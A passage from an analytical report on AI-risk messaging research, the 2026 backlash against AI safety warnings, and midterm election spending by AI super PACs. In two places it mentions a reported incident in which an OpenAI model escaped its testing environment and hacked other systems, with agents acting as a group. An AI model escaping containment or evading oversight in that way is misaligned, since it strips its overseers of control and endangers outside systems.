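| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. The exception is the impact rating in May, which narrowly missed the threshold. Participants were rating how significant a harm would be if it happened, and biased software may well seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction. The larger June round found no such drop, so the May result justifies little more than repeating the test.

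People in every group also thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential harm, and much more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harm includes human extinction. Perhaps participants couldn't picture extinction clearly enough to rate it higher, or perhaps they used the top of the scale for anything very bad.

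These results are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people worry less about other risks. They are weaker evidence about newspapers, foundations and parliaments, which have limited space, money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in its review of the dispute, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes's own summary, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, is more cautious than the paper's title. She says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

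It is hard to know what institutions would have done without the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted the surge of investment in AI, and that this investment then led to more concern about extinction, rather than the other way round. The paper accepts that a warning could distract from present harms if it concerned only future systems and openly played those harms down. Present harms do not appear to have been neglected in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and days later ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. The government and the foundations might have done more without the warnings, but critics have not yet shown this.

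Another complaint in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* is that fear of catastrophe can build support for licences that only the largest laboratories can afford. A warning could do this even if it also increased concern about every other harm, and opinion surveys wouldn't detect the effect.

### Why extinction came last in a contest

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against extinction messages. It tested 18 messages against each other to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025.

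Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 screens with four messages on each, chosen at random from the 18, and picked the most and the least compelling message on every screen. A person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18). A simple way to score the choices is:

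score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

MaxDiff makes people choose between messages, which is an advantage over asking them to rate each one separately, because many people give high marks to everything. But it can't show what effect a message has compared with saying nothing, as an invented example with two towns shows. Suppose a campaign knew how much each of four messages would change the share of people willing to sign a petition, and that people always correctly picked the most and least effective messages.

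| Message | True effect in Town A, in points | True effect in Town B, in points | MaxDiff score in either town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +12 | +3 | +1 |
| Children | +9 | +1 | 0 |
| Weapons | +6 | −2 | 0 |
| Extinction | +4 | −5 | −1 |

The test shows how messages rank against each other, but not whether they persuade people. Respondents choose one best and one worst message on every screen, so the scores must balance out around zero, and some message will always come last even if all of them work. An extinction message could win signatures in one town and lose them in another, yet get the same score in both. The test therefore can't support the stronger claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action".

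The ranking also depends on how the researchers worded the messages. The mental health theme's average fell sharply because people disliked one message, about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero. Three different sentences about extinction might have done better or worse than the ones tested. People were also predicting what would move them, and in the AI Impacts survey a message could seem compelling without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

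The four authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. They take extinction seriously and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to lose. However, their organisations have an interest in the kind of broad campaign the paper recommends.

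Hoes and Gilardi's results are consistent with the ranking. Extinction headlines made readers more concerned, but a campaign that can afford only one leaflet may still do better with a message about jobs. The ranking matters much less when an interviewer asks a scientist directly about extinction.

### Three explanations for the low ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages have limited effect because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these causes from research on other subjects and that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI.

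The argument that mentioning death puts people off rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. The theory implies that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention but then leads them to dismiss the message. But Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% after a talk on that book at Harvard, though the audience had chosen to come. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, who hadn't chosen their headlines, also became more concerned. In the MaxDiff test itself, weapons of mass destruction beat inequality, which is hard to explain if people mainly avoid messages about death.

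People also give other reasons for resisting the warning. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. The most common objection among those who disagreed was that other priorities mattered more. 36% gave this reason, and many of them named climate change. Someone who puts climate change ahead of AI doesn't seem to be avoiding the subject of death. However, terror management theory partly concerns defences people don't notice in themselves, so their stated reasons can't rule it out.

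People badly underestimate exponential growth, such as how much grain they would need if they put one grain on the first square of a chessboard and doubled the number on each square after that. Trippenbach and colleagues think a forecast such as "AI 2027" feels unrealistic for the same reason. But a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, which Wilson cites, found that 67% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, while 72% worried little or not at all about its risks. Most of the public had apparently accepted the prediction that depends on growth and still wasn't alarmed. This bias may make the warning seem less urgent by making people think such an AI is further away than it is, but it doesn't explain why they think a superintelligent machine would be harmless.

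The ranking fits better with the explanation that people don't connect extinction to their own lives, since jobs and children came first. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low for years, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. They acknowledge that searches follow the news and are a poor guide to lasting interest.

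The detailed MaxDiff results complicate this explanation. People aged 65 and over who had adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and people without children ranked the children theme second. Many of them must have been thinking about someone else's job or child. In focus groups, people who worried about their own jobs rarely saw a reason for political action, and often thought retraining was up to them.

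Research on personalised stories suggests a similar problem. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants used an AI's suggestions to write stories about their own lives under future policies, and distant risks came to feel closer. The paper warns that personal concerns could overshadow political ones. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a randomised test with American parents, found that personalised letters about climate change made readers more emotionally engaged but didn't consistently change their behaviour.

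To be persuaded, people may need an example of something that has already happened, even if it didn't happen to them. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial up or down as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it and hacked others. This made catastrophe seem plausible to listeners who might otherwise have dismissed it as scaremongering, most of whom had never heard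 of the incident.

Trippenbach and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Its viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The Engagious result suggests that an extinction message can be more persuasive when real events provide a precedent, even a small one. But the result comes from focus groups, and Engagious gives no sample size. It also changed other parts of the script, acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it dehumanises them. Any of these changes could have contributed. A randomised experiment with the same two scripts would be cheap to run and much more informative.

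### Frightening messages about health and climate

Researchers have studied fear for much longer in health campaigns, where a "fear appeal" describes a serious threat and recommends a response. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, an article on support for childhood vaccination, reports that the most comprehensive meta-analysis, by Tannenbaum and colleagues, concluded that fear appeals work. It adds that they can also provoke denial, perhaps more often when people feel unable to follow the advice. In one case described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children meant to promote vaccination strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

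Specialists still disagree about how to interpret this research. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Kok and colleagues argue that a threat changes behaviour only in people who are confident they can take the recommended action, and they doubt the studies that seem to show that scary pictures on cigarette packets work. *Change of risk behaviour in young people* reports that other researchers quickly accused Kok and colleagues of taking a one-sided view of the literature.

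The most popular explanation for the mixed results is the Extended Parallel Process Model. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes the model's two responses to a threat. People who believe that an action would work, and that they can take it, try to control the danger. People who don't believe this try to control their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the threat is exaggerated.

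If the model is right, AI is a difficult subject for fear appeals. *Misinformation lingers in memory* notes that frightening messages seem to work better for one-off actions, such as having a child vaccinated, which a parent can do in an afternoon. Signing a petition about AI is also a one-off action, but nobody who signs one can feel sure that it has made their family safer. Warnings might come closer to the vaccination case if they named a law and a vote due next month instead of only saying that the danger is enormous.

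Even in health, the evidence is mostly about attitudes. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. The only study that measured behaviour found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

Climate change resembles AI more closely, because individuals can't solve either problem alone. The classic evidence that dire warnings backfire is *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. The paper proposed that such warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the science. In the first of its two experiments, 97 Berkeley students read a news article on global warming that ended with either apocalyptic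 consequences or possible solutions. The Association for Psychological Science reports that those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming.

For the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 people online and had them unscramble sentences before answering questions about climate change. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", meant to strengthen their belief in a just world, and the others on sentences with the opposite message, meant to weaken it. The two experiments had a total of 142 participants. A decade later, the researchers themselves called the studies underpowered, meaning too small to give reliable results. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) proposed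 to repeat them with 6,860 people.

The original backfire effect was also narrow. Dire messages increased scepticism only among people with a strong belief in a just world, and only when the messages offered no solution. Equally dire messages that offered a solution reduced these people's scepticism.

Some evidence that fear works has also failed to replicate. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated their 2018 experiment, in which a threatening message about climate change had made people see more risk and feel readier for activism. These main effects did not appear the second time, according to *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals* in the replication database FORRT.

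Larger experiments have found little effect on what people say and even less on what they do. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations.

The most useful comparison for AI is a climate experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned them to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. The intervention designed to induce negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. No intervention, including this one, noticeably reduced belief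 in climate change or support for climate policy.

The result was different for effort, which was measured with a dull number-checking task. Participants could complete up to eight pages, and the researchers paid for a real tree to be planted for each one. People who had received the gloomy intervention seemed to complete fewer pages than the control group. So did those who had written a letter to someone in a future generation, although that exercise raised support for climate policy more than any other. The interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience, but some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time.

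An AI critic who judged this gloomy message by social media shares would have rated it the best of the 11, even though it led to fewer trees being planted than a page of literature did.

### Believing the warning and giving up

Surveys need to measure fatalism separately from belief, because a warning can convince more people of the danger and still lead fewer to act. Suppose that 400 people in a town of 1,000 believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and half of them would write to their representative about it, for a total of 200 letters. A frightening film then raises the number of believers to 500 but convinces many of them that nothing can be done, so only 36% would still write, and the total falls to 180. A survey that measured only belief would record a gain of ten percentage points and miss the drop in letters.

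The film could also lead people to deny the danger, the other way of controlling fear that the health researchers describe. Denial would reduce people's belief in the danger. Hoes and Gilardi found that concern about extinction rose, but this doesn't rule out resignation, because people who are resigned to the danger would still believe in it.

Few studies of AI warnings have looked for resignation. The Existential Risk Observatory found widespread support for government regulation among people whose awareness had risen, and 81% of Wilson's readers said they had become more supportive of regulation. These answers don't sound like despair, but someone who expects a law to fail can still support it in a survey. In the Engagious groups, some liberals liked the proposed rules but expected companies to flout them or governments to enforce them badly.

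Tiredness, rather than fatalism about climate change, may explain the fall in tree planting. A letter to a future generation had a similar effect, though it doesn't seem likely to cause despair.

Warnings can harm people by distressing them, even if those people keep acting. When the Observatory published its study, one reader objected to measuring success by how many people had acquired "a new nightmare". Someone who had heard about the danger at a talk some years earlier replied that it had caused them stress at times, but had also led to work they found meaningful, and that they had never regretted being told. But people who go on to work on AI risk are those whom the fear didn't paralyse, so their experience can't show how often it paralyses others.

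Many people feel powerless about AI, but much of that feeling has little to do with extinction. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, reports a survey by her institute at King's College London in which 70% of respondents thought avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible for them. She attributes the feeling to companies building the technology into workplaces and phones without asking anyone. She also describes people suing over copyright, marching against data centres and writing to their members of parliament in the tens of thousands. Feeling powerless as individuals apparently doesn't stop everyone from acting together, at least when they have a particular company, building or law to oppose.

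## How do defenders of AI answer the critics, and does it work?

In September 2026 a warning about AI reached a very large audience, and many of the replies attacked the people giving such warnings, focusing on who paid them, which movement they belonged to and what they stood to gain. There is little sign that these attacks won over the public, although the American president sided with the attackers. Both camps also spent heavily on the November elections, but the results are weaker evidence about their arguments than either camp claimed.

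### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report.

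Coxon's argument was narrower than that sentence suggests. He said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He argued that researchers who can see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

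Coxon's colleagues made it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled employee who had misdescribed his workplace. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company didn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that two other Anthropic safety researchers supported Coxon's account, and that one of them called it "broadly accurate". Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz described the risk as "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

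On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had acted as a group in the Hugging Face incident, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

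Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law made cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He didn't want to stop training new models, and he thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

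He also expected objections, writing that Anthropic's earlier warnings had brought accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain.

### The attacks on people who warn

Jensen Huang of Nvidia had made the first of those accusations two days before the essay appeared. At a Goldman Sachs conference, he suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity was creating a market for new products, and asked, "What better way to create demand than by manufacturing a problem?" Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, quotes the remark and points out that Huang has a commercial interest too. Data centres had brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue in its latest quarter.

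On 14 September President Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference run by the All-In podcast. Trump called runaway AI a hoax, compared data centres to oil, and said that slowing down would help China. Huang thanked him for "seeing through the trick". Trump also posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House shared a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

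In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), Tyler Johnston describes how he tried to find out who was driving the wider backlash. He used AI tools and targeted keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but posts making each one rose sharply immediately after Coxon resigned.

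Johnston traced much of the activity to overlapping groups with an interest in the outcome. They included two political groups with industry ties, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, as well as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and the White House. But some of the most active accounts had no known connection to the industry. A few of these were on the left and dismissed talk of danger as hype from the AI companies.

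Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises, so he belongs to the camp under attack. He is open about which side he favours, and he concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings.

Johnston searched for particular attacks and then studied accounts making them, so his collection can't show what share of all scepticism about AI risk came from insiders. It might have missed people who simply wrote that the whole thing sounded far-fetched. The timing of the posts doesn't prove coordination either. By the time he published, Coxon's thread had 173 million views, and almost anyone with an opinion about AI had a reason to post. A similar search for posts supporting Coxon would presumably have found a jump in the same week.

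Identical wording would be better evidence of coordination, because people who write independently seldom choose the same phrases. Johnston had looked for this in January 2026, in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, and found suspicious similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers who opposed a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. The September analysis mostly shows that people connected to the industry were loud and reacted quickly. They may have coordinated, but people who share interests and follow one another can also say similar things without instructions.

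### What the attackers say about money

Defenders who attack the critics mainly argue that the critics are running a paid campaign of their own. Before Coxon resigned, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* made this argument about Humans First, a group that presents itself as a conservative movement against the AI industry. The Dossier called the group "a censorship vehicle, constructed by the Effective Altruist (EA) left", and said its founders had recruited right-wing media figures to make it look bipartisan.

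Part of this is true, but the reported history of Humans First doesn't support the word "censorship". Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, discussed creating the group with two leaders of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. Readers who thought Humans First was a spontaneous conservative uprising would have good reason to feel misled. But Allen thought the critics' warnings were exaggerated and worked with them anyway, so he wasn't simply a front man.

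Zhou also extends the accusation to the experts, saying that the "whistleblowers" and the "players" are "all the same crowd". Zhou draws on a database by the writer Kevin Bass that maps the funding around METR. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the best-known donors to AI safety, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz also funds Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. METR announced in 2026 that it had received about $71 million in commitments within six months.

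These connections are a good reason to want evaluators whose income doesn't depend on people with shares in the companies they evaluate. They can also affect which dangers researchers study and which experts journalists call. But they are not evidence about whether Coxon described his employers accurately, or whether a future AI could escape control.

Some opponents suspected that the resignation was staged. MindStudio, a software company's blog, reported that a Wall Street Journal interview with Coxon appeared within minutes of his first post, and that staff at AI policy non-profits were among the first to share it. The blog called him "Jacob Kaczynski" throughout, so it isn't a reliable source for details. Even if it is right about the timing, people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first, and a planned announcement can still be honest.

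The industry's side has also manufactured support. In March 2026, Transformer reported that Build American AI, a pro-AI campaign group, was advertising its list of more than 500,000 supporters after spending at least $500,000 on ads to recruit them.

### Is the warning a corporate plot?

In his October essay, Alexander described three versions of the suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction for profit, and called all three "clearly false". In the first, the warnings are advertising, because software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running a business. In the second, they are a distraction, because newspaper space given to extinction can't go to plagiarism or water use. In the third and most popular version, the companies seek regulatory capture by persuading governments that only a few big firms can be trusted with AI, which gets rid of their smaller rivals.

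His first argument is that experts outside the companies are worried too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Several people have also given up money or jobs to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

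This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear. Alexander overstates his case a little when he says that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because he gives no comparable survey of company staff. Some of the outsiders also work for organisations within the network of donors that Zhou describes, but most of the academics in the survey don't, and their answers are enough to support Alexander's argument.

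Alexander also argues that the company leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In 2013, before Amodei worked in technology and before Anthropic existed, he discussed whether superintelligence might destroy humanity in a 62-page conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he voiced worries about how to get rival developers to cooperate on safety. He is unlikely to have been preparing to promote a company he would help found four years later. Finally, Alexander says that such plots would be "incredibly dumb" as a business strategy.

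All this shows that Amodei probably means what he says. The best answer to Alexander, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and agrees with him that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf doubts that an industry in that position should police itself. A sincere person can still propose rules that suit his company, perhaps without noticing, and evidence about what Amodei believed in 2013 can't rule that out.

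Amodei's plan gives this objection some force. He writes that coordinated pacing would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a smaller competitor might fear. Six days after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would lead evaluations of its models and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to Zhou, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. An evaluator that depends on a client's payments has a reason not to upset that client, even if both are honest.

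But Amodei wants more than self-regulation. He wants governments to make every leading company accept the outside evaluators, and in November he published proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The capture theory also doesn't easily explain OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to the campaign for light regulation. If strict rules clearly benefited the biggest laboratories, his donations would work against his own company's interests.

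The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, says that companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation" and later changed their position. The reversal is a reason to doubt their promises, but it looks more like opportunism than a long-running plot.

The crude and serious versions of the distraction theory differ in a similar way. Greenwood (2026) makes the complaint through satire in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagining a government that ignores aviation experts studying how drones might hit passenger jets and pays enthusiasts to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. This could happen without any company plotting it. The AI Now Institute (2025) argued that the prospect of a machine with general intelligence had become "the argument to end all other arguments", taking priority over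 every other policy aim.

Alexander's evidence about motives doesn't address this version, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi tested readers, not officials or funders. Greenwood's comparison works only if a dangerous superintelligence is about as likely as a dog with thumbs, which is the point in dispute.

### Did the attacks persuade anyone?

Nobody seems to have tested the attacks on a random sample of people, so it's unknown how many minds they changed. Johnston wrote that "in many ways, this effort is working", and his main example was the White House. But Trump's officials had been dismissing the critics since at least 2025, so their support doesn't show that the attacks converted anybody.

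Polling that Johnston cites suggests that the public salience of AI rose more in the week after the resignation than in the previous year. The attacks evidently didn't stop that rise, though it might have been larger without them. They may also have worked on some Republicans and failed with everyone else.

The industry's own behaviour gives a better clue. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the industry's campaign groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. People who pay for a message have good reason to believe in it, so their doubts carry some weight. However, those doubts were about election spending and may not apply to posts calling somebody a doomer, which cost almost nothing.

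### Campaign money in the midterms

Most of the election money passed through super PACs, American committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Each network supports candidates from both parties.

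Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent money to defeat candidates they considered friendly to the industry. They are less concerned with catastrophe than with who controls AI. Gage (2026) calculates in *The AI Factions* that pro-safety groups of both kinds outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. However, Leading the Future still had more than $20 million left at the end of these races.

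The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the result was not a clear victory for the industry because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores later argued in an interview with The Intercept, a news site, that the spending had drawn more attention to AI, though a losing candidate has reason to want to believe this.

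In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins. Leading the Future gave its biggest backing in a competitive race to Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) wrote that the industry's groups had done poorly "while safety PACs won big".

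The results look different when they are sorted by party. These are the general-election candidates whom Gage names, leaving out the safe seats that made up most of Leading the Future's wins:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won, none lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future | 1 won, none lost | none won, 3 lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever side paid for their advertising. In one Florida district, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry's candidate, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat the Republican whom Public First supported.

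All 11 of the two smaller groups' targets lost, but that count includes the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. The national swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and of the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

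A simple sum shows how badly a win can mislead. In a given district:

final margin = previous margin + national swing + effect of the campaign's advertising

Suppose a Democrat lost the last election by four points. The country then swings eight points towards the Democrats, but a pro-safety group runs advertisements so irritating that they reduce the candidate's margin by two points. The Democrat still wins by two (−4 + 8 − 2 = 2), and the group will claim credit for the victory even though its message backfired.

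Groups can also raise their win rates by backing candidates who are already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC claimed a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where a win would not have shown whether its message worked, even in an ordinary year.

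It isn't clear how many people were voting about AI. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report a poll just before the election in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The first poll asked voters to choose one issue from all their concerns, while the second asked about AI by name, and people can call many things a major factor. Hashim and colleagues concluded that AI fed into voters' concerns about jobs, electricity bills and corruption, but that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of it.

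That conclusion is more convincing because Transformer describes itself as focused on AI safety, so its writers had little reason to play the issue down. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) gives AI a larger role, saying that anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

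The best electoral evidence about AI itself comes from local ballots on data centres, because voters weren't choosing between parties. The industry lost 40 of 41 votes across ten states. The ballots were about large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so they show that people in many places don't want AI companies building near them, but not that voters fear extinction or had heard of Coxon.

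### How far this was counter-mobilisation

The critics certainly faced organised opposition, but it is less clear that they provoked it. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million, more than a year before Coxon resigned, and The Dossier was also attacking Humans First before the resignation. Earlier campaigns for regulation may have helped create the opposition, but the industry also had its own reasons to organise.

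Coxon and Amodei seem to have provoked a burst of activity from existing opponents. The clearest example is the attacks on METR, which Johnston thinks probably followed from Amodei's decision to name it. Election spending didn't follow this pattern. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash in late October, seven weeks after the resignation, and only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to The Intercept's analysis. A group that felt newly threatened might have spent more of its money.

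The industry's political spending provoked opposition. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic", which would make no sense if the industry hadn't already put money into politics. This opposition fits the definition of counter-mobilisation better than anything that happened to the critics in September.

Trump could still make the September backlash damaging for them. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027, but it would need Trump's signature unless two-thirds of each house voted to override him. Hashim thinks the election defeat could make Trump more willing to sign. If he refuses, it will be hard to blame Coxon or Amodei, because his administration was dismissing such warnings long before either spoke up in September.

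## Has public opinion moved towards the critics or split along party lines?

Americans worry about AI more than they did in 2021. Most of the increase came in 2023, and general concern has stayed about level since. Concern should have fallen if years of warnings had backfired on a large scale. The parties haven't split over whether AI is worrying, although by September 2026 Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call its risks very serious.

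Pollsters have to repeat a question in the same words to detect a change in opinion. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by a polling firm that works for Democrats, shows why. One slide reports that 18% of Americans were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's "long-term impact" on society, while 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about AI's "future development". Anyone who mistook these for results from two different dates would wrongly conclude that optimism had surged.

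### General concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. When it asked 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, August 2026). The table shows the percentage who were more concerned.

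| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
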